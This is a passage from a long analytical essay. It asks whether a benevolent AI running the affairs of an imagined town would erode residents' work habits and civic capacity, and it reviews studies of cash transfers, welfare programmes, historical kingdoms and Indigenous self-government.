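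The spread to other tasks is the most doubtful step. Helplessness did carry over from noise to anagrams in Hiroto and Seligman's experiments, but those people had repeatedly failed. People with a good AI repeatedly succeed, or at least watch it succeed, so they may conclude only that effort is useless for fractions, not that it's useless in general.

A shorter argument doesn't need the effects to spread from one kind of task to another, because in Ostrey the AI would take over budgets, disputes and planning as well as arithmetic. If drawing up a budget is like learning Trio, people who receive finished budgets will understand them less well than people who make their own, and will be worse at spotting problems in them. This is Mill's prediction about the debaters in the pub, and the experiments with programmers make it more plausible.

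The comparison with AI users fits some parts of governing better than others. Reading accounts and checking a contractor's estimate are technical skills, much like reading code. Persuading a hostile neighbour or judging whom to trust with the money is less like the tasks in these studies. People may learn these skills from family life, sport and friendship, which Ostrey would still have. The experience of the villagers in Sierra Leone also shows that practice in public business doesn't reliably change how people govern, so we can't assume that civic skill rises and falls with practice as programming skill does.

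### Skills that nobody needs

Arguably, losing a skill does no harm if a machine has made it unnecessary. Few people can shoe a horse or take a square root by hand, and hardly anyone is worse off. Sharma and colleagues don't regard it as a loss of power when people lose the ability to navigate by the stars but gain GPS, because they can still go where they want.

The reply is right about many of the skills in these studies. A programmer who will never use Trio again loses nothing by not learning it, and a resident of Ostrey whose boiler never breaks doesn't need a spanner. But the reply holds only if the machine is always there and people don't need the skill to learn something else they value or to check the machine. Liu and colleagues argue that students need fractions to learn algebra. People also need to be able to find faults in code for as long as they are responsible for what an AI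 writes.

The US Naval Academy dropped its training in celestial navigation in the late 1990s but brought it back in 2015 because an enemy might disable GPS. It could get help from the US Merchant Marine Academy, which had never stopped teaching the subject. If every town had an AI like Ostrey's, people who wanted to relearn how to govern might find no institution that still taught it.

Ostrey's AI doesn't fail in the scenario, so the town's services would not suffer if residents couldn't check or replace it. But governing also includes deciding what the services are for, and residents would lose practice at that, whereas a sailor who can't navigate by the stars still chooses where to go. Sharma and colleagues make an exception to their point about GPS for skills that people need in order to see their situation accurately, judge it by their own values and act on that judgement.

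## What secure income and welfare do to effort and political activity

Ostrey's AI does people's work for them and gives everyone a comfortable income. Critics of handouts have long argued that comfort alone makes people idle and indifferent to public affairs. If they are right, Ostrey would still have this problem even if the AI gave the council back. Researchers have been able to test this part of the erosion claim over several years of ordinary life, because governments, charities and lotteries have all given people money they didn't have to work for.

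### A thousand dollars a month

*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports on a randomised trial in Texas and Illinois. From November 2020 to October 2023, two non-profits gave 1,000 people $1,000 a month with no conditions, while a comparison group of 2,000 got $50 a month. Participants were aged 21 to 40 and had low incomes. Their household income had averaged about $29,900 a year, so the larger payment raised it by about 40 per cent.

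People who got the larger payment worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group, and their partners' hours fell by about as much. They were also about 4 percentage points less likely to have a job. Excluding the payments, their own income was about $1,800 a year, or 5 or 6 per cent, lower than it would otherwise have been.

Participants recorded their days in a phone app. The largest share of the time they saved went to leisure, and they spent no more time on childcare, exercise or improving themselves. They became more interested in starting a business but were no more likely to start one. They felt better than the comparison group in the first year, but not in the second or third.

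Parents may have put in more effort in ways the diaries missed. Krause, Rhodes and colleagues (2025) found in *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Parenting and Children* that parents in the same trial spent more on their children and reported supervising them more closely.

The effect on work grew during the trial, which is consistent with people gradually losing the habit of working. But recipients did more to look for jobs in the final year, and the employment gap seems to have narrowed. After the payments stopped, the gap was smaller still and no longer statistically significant, though the estimate is too rough to show that it had closed. I read this as people taking some time off while they could afford it, rather than losing the drive to work.

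Smaller trials suggest even less harm to employment. Corinth and Mayhew (2026), in *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, counted at least 122 American pilots between 2017 and 2025. In the 30 randomised trials with published results on jobs, the payments raised the share of people in work by 0.8 percentage points on average. I give the trial in Texas and Illinois more weight than this average because it paid more per person than the other recent trials that Vivalt and colleagues discuss, and only four of the 30 trials paid 500 people or more.

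All these payments were temporary, and few people could have lived on them. Anyone who knows the money will stop in three years has a good reason to keep their job.

### Lottery winners

A large lottery prize can last a lifetime, and chance decides who gets it. In 2001 Guido Imbens, Donald Rubin and Bruce Sacerdote found that winners in Massachusetts, who received their prizes in yearly instalments, earned about 11 cents less for each dollar of prize money. David Cesarini and colleagues reported in 2017 that Swedish winners' yearly earnings fell by about 1 per cent of the prize, or about $1,000 a year for a $100,000 prize. Mikhail Golosov and colleagues found a drop about twice as large among American winners. Vivalt and colleagues describe their own result as arguably larger than the first two and smaller than the third.

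Most people keep working after a windfall, though they work less, and some stop altogether. But winners still live among people with jobs. If a whole town won at once, the habit of working might weaken faster than these studies suggest, because residents who stopped working would know many others who had stopped too.

Winning the lottery doesn't seem to make people miserable. A famous 1978 study by Philip Brickman and colleagues found that 22 winners in Illinois were no happier than other people and took less pleasure in everyday things, but the researchers had no record of how the winners had felt before. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and Cesarini surveyed more than 3,000 Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after a draw. They found that winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives, with no sign that the effect faded. The prizes had less effect on happiness and mental health.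 These results suggest that Ostrey's residents would probably be content, but they don't show whether the residents could run a town.

### Money and voting

*The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior* (Broockman and colleagues, 2024) found that cash payments to people in Texas and Illinois had no effect on their political participation. People with higher incomes vote more in most rich democracies, but the study could rule out an effect as large as that difference in turnout would predict. It therefore doesn't support the idea that comfort alone would make Ostrey's residents either keener citizens or more apathetic. The payments didn't change trust in government or support for democracy either, and there was some evidence that recipients came to think work more important.

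Interviews in *Key Findings*, published by OpenResearch, the organisation behind the trial, help to explain this. Almost all recipients said the money had not changed how involved they were in politics. One started going to political events because she made a politically active friend while volunteering at a health clinic. Another stopped following politics because "my personal peace is more important".

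Extra family income may affect children's later voting more than their parents' voting. In the late 1990s, the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians in North Carolina opened a casino and began paying each member an equal share of part of the profits, several thousand dollars a year. Researchers were already following a group of local children, both Cherokee and not, so they could compare those whose families received the money for different lengths of their childhood, or never. Akee, Copeland and colleagues (2018), in *Family Income and the Intergenerational Transmission of Voting Behavior*, found that the money made children from poorer families more likely to vote as adults. It had no effect on parents' voting, whatever their earlier income.

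The generation that grew up with the money became more politically active, which is the opposite of what the erosion claim would predict if secure income were the cause. But these children had been poor, and the payments probably relieved problems that had kept them from becoming voters. A child in Ostrey who already has everything might get no such benefit. The Cherokee also owned the casino and had their own tribal government, so the money didn't come from a guardian who had taken over their decisions.

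### When the work disappears

All these people could keep their jobs if they wanted them, but the residents of Ostrey can't. The classic study of what happens when work disappears took place in Marienthal, an Austrian village that depended on a textile factory until the factory closed around 1930. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel led a team that studied the village's 478 families in the winter of 1931–32, when about three-quarters of them had nobody in work. They published the results in 1933.

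The villagers had far more free time but did less with it. The workers' library stopped charging for loans, yet borrowing fell by about half between 1929 and 1931. Subscriptions to the Social Democrats' main newspaper fell by about 60 per cent, although unemployed readers could get it cheaply. A lighter paper from the same party lost far fewer subscribers. Membership of political organisations fell too. When the researchers asked men to write down how they had spent the day, many could account for very little of it.

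Drive and civic habits both declined in Marienthal within two or three years, which fits the erosion claim. But the villagers had also become very poor, and hunger and worry could explain much of their apathy. Unemployment relief was much lower than their wages had been, and for some families it had run out. The researchers sorted families by how well they were coping and found that the "unbroken" ones had about 34 schillings a month for each adult, counting children as fractions of an adult, while the apathetic ones had about 19.

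The experience of the village's women suggests that poverty was not the whole cause. They had lost their factory wages too, and had less to cook with, but running their households still gave their days a structure that the men's had lost. The researchers described the women as unpaid rather than unemployed.

A more recent experiment separates the effects of losing a role from those of losing an income. Reshmaan Hussam, Erin Kelley, Gregory Lane and Fatima Zahra worked with 745 Rohingya refugees in camps in Bangladesh, where work was scarce. They randomly gave some refugees a simple paid job and others the same amount of money without work, and compared both with a third group. In 2022 they reported that the job improved psychological well-being much more than the money alone did. About two-thirds of those with jobs were willing to keep working for a time without pay.

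The experiment lasted only a couple of months and didn't measure political activity. Its participants had also been idle against their will for years, so a job may have meant more to them than it would to a resident of Ostrey with a garden and a choir. Still, it is good evidence that an income doesn't replace everything a job provides.

Unemployment hurts people partly because they lose the respect that comes from doing what others expect of them. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb showed in 2014 that long-term unemployed Germans became markedly more satisfied with life when they reached retirement, although their daily lives hardly changed. They still had no job, but nobody expected them to have one any more. Nobody in Ostrey expects anyone to work, so its residents should be spared this part of the harm.

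Retirement is a closer comparison than Marienthal, because most pensioners have lost a role and kept an income. In a 2010 paper, Susann Rohwedder and Robert Willis compared people in their early sixties in the United States and Europe. They found that people in countries where pension rules encouraged early retirement remembered fewer words from a list, and concluded that retiring damages memory. Paul Bingley and Alessandro Martinello replied that people in the countries with later retirement also had more schooling, which exaggerated the effect.

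Studies that follow individuals find milder effects. Baowen Xue and colleagues tracked 3,433 British civil servants for up to 14 years on either side of retirement. Their verbal memory declined 38 per cent faster after retirement than before, but their reasoning and verbal fluency didn't decline any faster. Norma Coe and colleagues studied Americans whose employers had offered them early retirement, and found no clear harm to office workers and possibly some benefit to manual workers. In China, researchers who studied the same new rural pension reached opposite conclusions about whether it helped or harmed old people's minds.

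Any memory loss that retirement causes is probably modest and depends on what people did before and do afterwards. Retired people have also spent decades working, so their experience resembles that of the first generation in Ostrey. Nobody has studied people who lived their whole lives as retirees do.

### What people learn from public programmes

Pensioners in the United States are among the most politically active citizens, which also counts against the idea that people without jobs lose interest in politics. The political scientist Andrea Campbell argued in *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) that Social Security, the public pension, helped make them active.

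This is an example of policy feedback, the effect of a public programme on the political behaviour of the people it serves. A later review by Campbell (2012) describes how policies shape people's capacities, interests and beliefs, which influence later policies. A programme can give people resources, such as money and free time, and something worth defending. People can also learn from it what to expect from officials and whether speaking up does any good.

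Social Security gave pensioners an income to live on and a reason to watch Congress, and interest groups recruited them to defend it. The effect on political activity was largest among pensioners on low incomes. A pensioner who writes to a member of Congress may help prevent a cut. Ostrey's residents would have the money and time to organise but no similar reason to do so, because they have no vote over their income and no cut to fear.

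The GI Bill of 1944 paid for American veterans of the Second World War to study or train. About half of them, 7.8 million people, used it, according to a summary of Mettler's *Bringing the State Back In to Civic Engagement* (2002). In *How the G.I. Bill Built the Middle Class and Enhanced Democracy*, Mettler reports that veterans who used it later belonged to 50 per cent more civic associations than those who didn't, and were more politically active. Mettler thinks this was partly because the programme treated working-class veterans fairly and as full citizens.

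*No Soldier Left Behind*, a hostile review in the Claremont Review of Books, objects that everyone who used the GI Bill had also served in the armed forces. Military service may well have made veterans public-spirited, but it can't alone explain the difference between those who used the benefit and those who didn't, because both groups had served. A stronger objection is that people who choose to go to college may already be more inclined to join organizations. The veterans had also risked their lives before they received anything, so their experience may not show how people respond to a benefit they did nothing to earn.

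Other programmes discourage their recipients. *Lessons of Welfare* (Soss, 1999) compared people on Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC), then the American cash benefit for poor families, with people receiving disability insurance. AFDC recipients depended on caseworkers with wide powers and often concluded that it was useless or risky to complain. People on disability insurance dealt with a more distant office that followed set rules, and their experience was less discouraging. Both groups treated their own programme as evidence of how government in general behaves.

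AFDC recipients were confident in their own abilities, and many were proud of having worked out a difficult system. But they didn't expect the government to listen, so they took less part in politics. This is another case of people keeping their skills without using them. However, Soss interviewed a small number of people and couldn't rule out that the differences existed before people applied.

### Three programmes for poor families

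*From Policy to Polity* (Bruch, Ferree and Soss, 2010) tested these ideas on a much larger group. It used interviews with 7,529 mostly low-income parents of young children in 20 American cities to compare three programmes that treat people very differently.

Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF), which replaced AFDC after 1996, pays cash to poor families with children. Caseworkers direct and supervise recipients, who may lose money if they break the rules. In public housing, officials mostly apply fixed rules and have little to do with tenants. Head Start, a preschool programme, invites parents to join local councils that help run it.

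The table gives odds ratios, which compare people in a programme with otherwise similar people outside it. A figure of 1 means no difference, and a lower figure means people in the programme were less active. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result. "Political activity" includes voting. The two rows that divide TANF by state come from a separate analysis.

| Programme | Voting | Political activity | Civic groups |
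|---|---|---|---|
| TANF | 0.85* | 0.85* | 0.84* |
| Public housing | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Head Start | 1.18 | 1.17 | 1.26* |
| TANF, strict states | 0.80* | 0.79* | 0.69* |
| TANF, milder states | 0.90 | 0.92 | 1.03 |

These effects are moderate. About 44 per cent of the sample, which included non-citizens, had voted in November 2000, and an odds ratio of 0.85 would lower that to about 40 per cent. About 42 per cent had taken part in a civic group such as a church group, union or community organisation. The ratio for Head Start would raise that to about 48 per cent, and the ratio for TANF in strict states would lower it to about 33 per cent.

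People who need welfare may be less politically active to begin with. Bruch and colleagues therefore accounted for many factors that most political surveys omit, including unpaid bills, criminal convictions, drug use and domestic violence. They also compared TANF recipients in different states, who should resemble one another more closely than recipients resemble non-recipients. They counted a state as strict if it had enough of three features, which were tougher work requirements than federal law demanded, shorter time limits and harsh penalties. They argue that such rules probably put off the least motivated applicants, which would make recipients in strict states look more active.

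This careful answer leaves some doubts. Strict rules might also put off people with better alternatives, leaving the most desperate on welfare. Parents who enrol a child in Head Start may already be unusually active. The difference in voting between strict and milder states is small enough to be chance, although the difference in civic group involvement isn't. Many of the interviews that recorded welfare use took place after the November 2000 election, so some parents may have voted, or stayed at home, before they ever received TANF. The results on civic groups cover the year before the last interview, so they avoid most of this problem and are the most convincing.

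Bruch and colleagues also found that parents were no more active in states that paid higher benefits, and that higher benefits did not significantly reduce the effect of strict rules. But American states all pay fairly little, so these results can't show what a comfortable income would do.

### Mead's case for supervision

The political scientist Lawrence Mead draws nearly the opposite conclusion about supervision. In *Beyond Entitlement* (1986) and later work, he argues that many long-term poor people want to work and obey the law, but their lives are too disordered for them to do so consistently. In his view, benefits without conditions excuse them from duties that everyone else has, and so leave them outside the community of citizens. Requiring them to work, and checking that they do, helps them live as they already wish to. Once they meet the same obligations as their neighbours, they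 can make demands on the government as equals.

Mead's argument resembles the first stage of Mill's education for self-rule, in which people learn steady work under someone else's direction. Some evidence supports the argument as it applies to work. In a large set of American experiments in the 1990s, governments required randomly chosen welfare recipients to join work programmes. Most programmes raised employment in the first few years, but much of the gain had faded by the fifth.

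Mead has less evidence that supervision makes people active citizens. In the Bruch study, TANF recipients in strict states were less involved than those in milder ones, the opposite of what we would expect if supervision had this effect. Mead's best reply is selection bias, since he thinks earlier studies of this kind mostly detected differences between the people who enter programmes. People may also need more than a few years of steady work before they turn to public affairs. Supporters of supervision would then need to show that people eventually do so, and I don't know of a study that shows this.

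Mead would probably dislike Ostrey more than many of his opponents would. Its AI requires no work and checks up on nobody, which makes Ostrey an extremely permissive welfare state. On his account, the residents would lose the duties that make people equals, and those duties would be hard to restore because no necessary work is left.

### The same money with fewer conditions

Finland came close to testing the effect of a benefit's conditions separately from the effect of its size. In January 2017 the government randomly chose 2,000 unemployed people to receive a basic income of €560 a month for two years. This was about what they would have received in unemployment benefit, but they could keep it if they found a job or stopped looking for one. The comparison group stayed on ordinary benefits and risked losing them if they broke the rules.

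Hirvonen, Schafer and Tukiainen, in *Policy feedback and voter turnout* (2024), matched the participants to official voting records. In the local elections that April, about 36 per cent of the comparison group voted. The basic income raised turnout by about 3 percentage points, though this result is statistically significant only by a lenient standard. Among people who were neither regular voters nor habitual non-voters, turnout rose by 6.5 points, which is much less likely to be chance. In this group, the effect was still about 5 points in the 2019 national election, after the payments had ended. By 2021 the difference was smaller and could have been chance.

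The rise seems to have come from people who remained unemployed and so had about as much money as before. People who found jobs, and so gained extra income, showed no increase. This suggests that being free of conditions mattered more than the money, although there were too few people to be sure that the two groups differed. In a separate survey, recipients reported more trust in parliament and other people, but fewer than 30 per cent of those contacted replied.

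The voting records covered only 655 of the 2,000 recipients. The first election took place about three months after the payments began, when recipients had just received a letter saying they were part of a special national experiment. Some may have voted because they felt the government had noticed them, rather than because of the payments themselves.

In the first year of the Finnish trial, 65 per cent of recipients drew up a job-search plan with a caseworker, even though they no longer had to cooperate with the employment office. Among people who could be penalised for refusing, 70 per cent did. Most of those who made a plan under threat of a penalty would apparently have made one anyway.

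Together with the American results, this suggests that larger payments lead people to work somewhat less, while adults' political activity depends more on how a programme treats them. In Texas and Illinois, $1,000 a month from a charity did not change political activity, but in Finland, keeping payments the same and easing the conditions seems to have raised turnout. The Cherokee children are an exception, and Alaska and Brazil may be too, since non-randomised studies there have linked cash payments to higher turnout. Poor people may need more money before they can take part in politics at all.

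Ostrey's AI would treat people well by most of these standards. It is fair and polite, never threatens to stop anyone's income, and explains its decisions. In that respect it is most like public housing, which had no clear effect on people's civic lives, or the Finnish basic income, which may have helped them. But Ostrey's AI gives people no part in its decisions, whereas Head Start, the only one of the three American programmes that seemed to make people more active, gave parents some part in decisions.

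Frances Fox Piven, a sociologist who has studied welfare for decades, told Stanford Social Innovation Review that people also draw on other parts of their surroundings and "are not just putty shaped by institutions". A mother who learned from her caseworker that complaining was useless might learn something different from her union or her child's preschool. If people judge government by the programme they know best, as Soss found, a resident of Ostrey would learn that government treats them kindly and runs well without them. The town has no other public body where they might learn something different.

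## Peoples governed from above, and what happened when they governed themselves

Most studies of income and welfare follow people for a few years. Kingdoms and empires can last for centuries, and their subjects pass on to their children the habits they form under that rule. Some of these subject peoples later had to govern themselves, so their histories can show how long such habits last.

No ruler in these histories was much like Ostrey's AI. Some governed competently and a few had good intentions, but most took more from their subjects than they gave.

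### One people on two banks of a river

Early in the seventeenth century, an outsider named Shyaam overthrew the chief of the Bushong, a people in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and united the nearby villages into the Kuba Kingdom. It became an unusually well-organised state, with taxes, police, an army, courts with juries and several levels of appeal, and a council that could veto the king's orders. The kingdom expanded to three large rivers and mostly stopped there.

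The Lele lived on the far bank of one of these rivers, the Kasai. They had migrated to the region with the Bushong, spoke a related language and traced their descent from the same mythical first man, Woot, but they never formed a state. The anthropologist Mary Douglas wrote that nobody in a Lele village could give an order and expect others to obey it. Geography had put some of these related peoples inside a strong state and left others outside, which makes this a natural experiment.

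Lowes, Nunn and colleagues (2017), in *The Evolution of Culture and Institutions*, tested people from both groups in Kananga, a city outside the old kingdom where everyone lived under the same police and courts. Their widest comparison covered 499 people with roots in or near the kingdom, 80 of them Kuba. A narrower one covered 105 descendants of Woot, 61 of them Kuba and 44 Lele. The narrowest compared the same 44 Lele with 38 Bushong, whose ancestors had lived at the centre of the kingdom and supplied many of its officials.

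In the first experiment, each person sat alone in a tent with thirty 100-franc notes, worth two or three days' wages in total, and a die with three black sides and three white ones. Before each roll, players silently chose which colour stood for themselves and which for somebody else, such as a stranger in the city or the provincial government. The roll then determined who should get the note. Nobody could tell whether an individual had cheated, but honest players would on average give away half the money, or 1,500 francs, so the researchers could tell how much a whole group had cheated.

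People gave away only about 1,000 francs on average, so cheating was widespread. After allowing for age and sex, the Kuba gave away 88 francs less than other people in the widest comparison, 165 less in the second and 210 less in the third. In the other experiment, people had ten notes to divide between themselves and a stranger, and could steal some first. Ten per cent of the Kuba stole at least once, compared with 3.8 per cent of everyone else.

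Those percentages amount to 8 thieves among the Kuba and 16 among the rest, so the theft result is weak evidence by itself. The die result is stronger but still imprecise, since the true gap between the Kuba and the Lele could be anything from about 25 to 300 francs. Lowes and colleagues also checked whether the Kuba were richer, less generous, less trusting of foreign researchers or quicker to understand the games, and none of these explained the difference. But they studied only one kingdom, so anything else that happened on one side of the river would look like an effect of the kingdom. The nursing-home experiment has the same problem because it compared only two floors.

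The kingdom was competent by most accounts, and Douglas found the Lele poorer and more quarrelsome. It was less clearly benevolent, since it kept slaves and gave 18 aristocratic clans a privileged place in government. It also gave its subjects juries, which Tocqueville valued as a school for citizens. If their descendants are less inclined to keep rules that nobody enforces, the likelier reason is how well the kingdom enforced its rules, and probably not a lack of public duties.

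### What parents teach when the state keeps order

Economists call this crowding out: people's own motives or norms weaken when outside rules or rewards do the same job. Deci looked for a similar effect in students over three sessions with a puzzle. In a kingdom, the effect would have to work across generations. Lowes and colleagues take their explanation from Tabellini's *The Scope of Cooperation* (2008), a mathematical model of how parents choose which values to pass on. The parents in the model dislike seeing their children cheat, but teaching a child to dislike cheating takes effort, so they do it only if it will change how the child behaves.

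As an invented example, suppose that teaching a child honesty takes a parent 3 points of effort, and that a parent whose child cheats feels 10 points of shame. Without a state, 60 per cent of untaught children cheat, and 20 per cent of taught ones do. Teaching therefore cuts a parent's expected shame from 6 points to 2. This 4-point reduction is larger than the 3 points of effort, so parents teach.

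An effective police force then reduces cheating to 10 per cent among untaught children and 5 per cent among taught ones. Teaching now cuts the expected shame only from 1 point to half a point, which isn't worth the effort, so parents stop teaching. Cheating has fallen from 20 per cent to 10, and everybody is better off. But if the police disappear a generation later, cheating rises to 60 per cent, three times its level before the police came.

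Tabellini assumes that parents judge their children by their own values, and these parents grew up without being taught. If they feel only 5 points of shame when a child cheats, teaching gains them 2 points but takes 3 points of effort, so they still don't teach. Norms can stay weak long after the original reason for neglecting them has gone.

Lowes and colleagues found some support for this when they asked people which of eleven qualities children should learn at home. Four of the qualities, including obedience and a feeling of responsibility, were about following rules. The descendants of Woot chose 63 per cent of these four on average, and the Kuba's share was 16 percentage points lower than the Lele's. The Kuba also chose slightly fewer of the unrelated qualities, such as imagination, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

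In Tabellini's model, good policing can weaken or strengthen morals, depending on which dealings the state polices, because people feel less obliged to be honest with someone distant from them. When the state polices dealings between neighbours, people behave alike whether or not they were taught to be honest, so parents lose their reason to teach honesty. Policing dealings between strangers can persuade people who were taught honesty to be honest where the untaught would still cheat. Teaching then makes more difference than before, so parents do more of it. Tabellini expects a modern legal system to have this second effect, while Lowes and colleagues assume that the first applied within the Kuba Kingdom.

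Ostrey's AI polices both kinds of dealing so well that a child's character hardly affects whether the neighbours come to harm. The child's parents would have even less reason to teach honesty than Kuba parents had. They might still teach it because they value it for itself, or because the AI doesn't enforce friendship and nobody wants a liar for a friend.

### The same game in Rwanda

A version of the same game produced the opposite result in Rwanda. Heldring (2021), in *The Origins of Violence in Rwanda*, compared villages by how early they came under the Nyiginya kingdom, which spread across the country between about 1700 and 1897. The 2019 version of the paper describes an experiment with 420 people who lived near an abandoned eighteenth-century border of the kingdom. People on the side where the state had arrived about a century earlier followed the rule more faithfully, although it cost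 them money and nobody was watching. Their birthplace mattered more than where they lived now, which suggests that they had learned to follow rules at home.

Obedience had terrible consequences in 1994, when the Rwandan government organised the genocide of the Tutsi minority and called on ordinary people to take part. Villages that had come under the kingdom a century earlier than others had about twice as much violence. But in the years just before, when the government was fighting rebels and wanted order, these villages had been less violent. If they had been poorer or more hostile to the Tutsi, they should have been more violent in both periods. The reversal makes more sense if people there were more willing to do whatever the government demanded.

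These villagers were as likely as other Rwandans to attend village meetings but less likely to speak at them, and officials were more often the only speakers.

Several differences between the two states could explain why the Kuba kingdom seems to have weakened rule-keeping and the Rwandan kingdom to have strengthened it. The Rwandan kingdom was a hierarchy of patrons and clients, in which people owed personal loyalty to those above them. The Kuba had courts and councils that could overrule powerful men. Rwanda also still has a strong state that expects obedience, whereas the Kuba in the study lived in a Congolese city, where the state is much weaker. The studies also made different comparisons. Lowes and colleagues compared a state with no state, while Heldring compared longer and shorter rule by one state. With only one kingdom showing each effect, nobody can tell which difference matters.

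Neither people makes a good model for self-government. Civic virtue includes keeping shared rules without being forced to, which the Rwandans did better, but people who keep every rule and never object to one are easy to misrule. The Nyiginya kings were not benevolent and demanded forced labour from many of their subjects, so people may have first kept quiet at meetings out of caution. Ostrey's AI would never punish anyone for speaking, but residents might still fall silent because, after a few generations of good decisions, they would expect the AI to be right.

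### Reservations run from Washington

In the United States, federal agencies, mainly the Bureau of Indian Affairs, ran most of the public business of American Indian reservations from the late nineteenth century until the 1970s. According to Cornell and Kalt (2010), in *American Indian Self-Determination*, tribal governments generally worked under standard constitutions from Washington dating to the 1930s, and their limited self-rule consisted mostly of "advising and complaining" about federal decisions. The residents of Ostrey have almost exactly the same rights.

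But the federal government was a much worse ruler than Ostrey's AI. Its officials often claimed to act for Indians' own good, as Mill's colonial administrators did in India, but it had taken most of the tribes' land, and in the 1950s and 1960s it tried to abolish many tribal governments. The Bureau also failed to account for more than a century of income from land and minerals that it leased on Indians' behalf. People on reservations were the poorest identifiable group in the country. Their history can therefore show whether people with very little recent practice at governing can take over, but not how benevolent, competent rule affects people.

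Native Americans clearly wanted to govern themselves. Activists occupied the headquarters of the Bureau of Indian Affairs in the early 1970s, and in 1975 Congress passed a law that let tribes take over federal programmes under contract. At first tribes had to follow federal rules and priorities, but amendments in 1988 and 1994 let them set their own priorities, design programmes and reallocate money. Tribes rewrote their constitutions, set up courts and police forces, raised taxes and started businesses, although most began with hardly anyone who had experience of governing.

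Many tribes did well once they governed themselves. The Citizen Potawatomi Nation in Oklahoma had 550 dollars in the bank in the late 1970s and used an old trailer as its headquarters. It later built courts good enough that a neighbouring non-Indian township chose to use them instead of the state's. Cornell and Kalt also cite a study of 75 tribes, which found that tribal forests produced more timber, and that it sold for higher prices, as skilled jobs moved from the Bureau of Indian Affairs to the tribes. In a survey that relied on tribal health programmes' own reports, 86 per cent of those with the most local control reported shorter waiting times since taking over, and none reported longer ones.

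Kalt (2022), in *American Indian Self-Determination Through Self-Governance*, reports that real income per person among Native Americans on reservations, outside Alaska and most of Oklahoma, rose 61 per cent after 1989, compared with 17 per cent for Americans in general. Poverty among reservation families with children fell from 47 per cent to under 24 per cent. Kalt advocates tribal self-government as well as studying it, and helped found a Harvard project that advises tribes on it.

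Casinos alone don't explain the growth, although tribal gambling expanded at about the same time and some of it changed civic life directly, as the Cherokee payments did. During the 1990s, income per person rose 30 per cent on reservations without casinos and 36 per cent on those with them, compared with 11 per cent in the whole country. Casino revenue was also too concentrated to have raised the average very much, since tribes with about 5 per cent of the population took in 56 per cent of it in 1998. Bureau spending doesn't explain the growth either, because the Bureau's budget shrank slightly in real terms over the decade.

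That answers the casino explanation fairly well, but some doubts remain. The long boom of the 1990s helped poor places in general, and incomes grow faster in percentage terms from a low base. People on a reservation without a casino could work at one on a neighbouring reservation. Cornell and Kalt report that tribes which let the federal government keep running their programmes made little or no progress, but those tribes may have had the fewest capable administrators to begin with.

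The timing is also awkward, because self-determination became law in 1975 but real incomes on reservations fell during the 1980s. Kalt blames federal budget cuts and says that running somebody else's programme by their rules wasn't real self-government. His explanation fits the idea that responsibility has to be real to do any good, but it's also easy to say after the event.

A 2014 study by the economist Christian Dippel shows that some damage lasted. In the nineteenth century, the government forced several independent bands to share one reservation in some places but not in others. Dippel found that the reservations with mixed bands were about 30 per cent poorer than the rest, even among reservations of the same tribe. Much of the gap opened after the 1980s, when tribes gained more power and the once-separate bands had more to fight over. People on these reservations still knew how to govern,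 but the forced mixing had left them with communities that were harder to govern.

Even allowing generously for the boom, the tribes' record is strong evidence that lost civic skill can be regained. After about three generations of outside management, many tribes built working governments within about twenty years. But they had much to build on. Cornell and Kalt note that tribes where more people still speak their own language tend to govern themselves better, so some of what they needed had survived outside the institutions that Washington ran. The tribes could also hire lawyers and send students to universities in a country full of working governments.

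### Self-government and suicide in British Columbia

Self-government may also affect how much people want to live. *Cultural Continuity as a Hedge Against Suicide in Canada's First Nations* (Chandler and Lalonde, 1998) examined youth suicide in 196 bands, the local communities of British Columbia's First Nations. Young Aboriginal people there killed themselves at several times the rate of other young people, but 111 of the bands had no youth suicides in the five years studied.

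Chandler and Lalonde counted six signs that a band was preserving its culture and taking charge of its affairs: self-government, early action on land claims, a building for cultural use, and control of schools, health care, and police and fire services. A band counted as self-governing if it had won a legal right to substantial economic and political independence in its territory. The youth suicide rate was 18 per 100,000 a year in self-governing bands and 121 in the others, the largest difference for any of the six signs. There were no youth suicides in bands with all six.

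These rates are based on only 97 deaths, and only about 12 per cent of young people lived in self-governing bands. The rates imply that those bands had 2 deaths, when equal rates would have given them about 12. That gap would be very unlikely to arise by chance if the deaths were independent, but they may not be, because one suicide in a small community can lead to more.

Many bands had no suicides, but chance alone would have left about 119 of the 196 bands without one if all had been the same size and faced the same risk. Chandler and Lalonde knew that rates based on small numbers could be misleading, so they also grouped the bands into 29 tribal councils. The suicide rates still varied a great deal.

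Chandler and Lalonde repeated the study for 1993 to 2000. Their 2008 book chapter on both periods, *Cultural Continuity as a Moderator of Suicide Risk among Canada's First Nations*, reports that each of the six signs was again associated with fewer suicides. Bands with high or low rates in the first period generally had them again in the second, which is better evidence that the differences are real than the number of bands without deaths. The chapter also states that over 90 per cent of the youth suicides in the first period happened in fewer than 10 per cent of the bands. This can't be right if 85 bands had at least one suicide each, because the worst-hit 19 would then have had at most 31 of the 97 deaths.

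Poverty doesn't seem to explain the pattern. A combined measure of income sources, crowding, schooling and employment had almost no correlation with suicide. But self-government never appeared without some of the other signs, and nearly every self-governing band had most of them, so the study can't separate the effect of self-government from theirs. A close community with able leaders might both win self-government and keep its young people safe. Chandler and Lalonde think young people are protected by a sense of connection with their people's past and future, and that self-government is only one sign of that connection.

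Canadian governments had tried for generations to stamp out Aboriginal cultures, partly by taking children from their families, so the finding is evidence about recovering from hostile rule. Ostrey's AI wouldn't attack anyone's culture. But if Chandler and Lalonde are right about the cause, the finding is still a warning about Ostrey, because young people there would have a well-run future that they and their neighbours had no part in shaping.

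### After communism

East Germany was paternalistic and resembled Ostrey in what it promised, but it was neither kind nor very competent. The state guaranteed work, housing, health care and childcare, and the historian Konrad Jarausch has called it a welfare dictatorship. It also shot people who tried to leave, spied on its citizens on an enormous scale and fell far behind West Germany in wealth.

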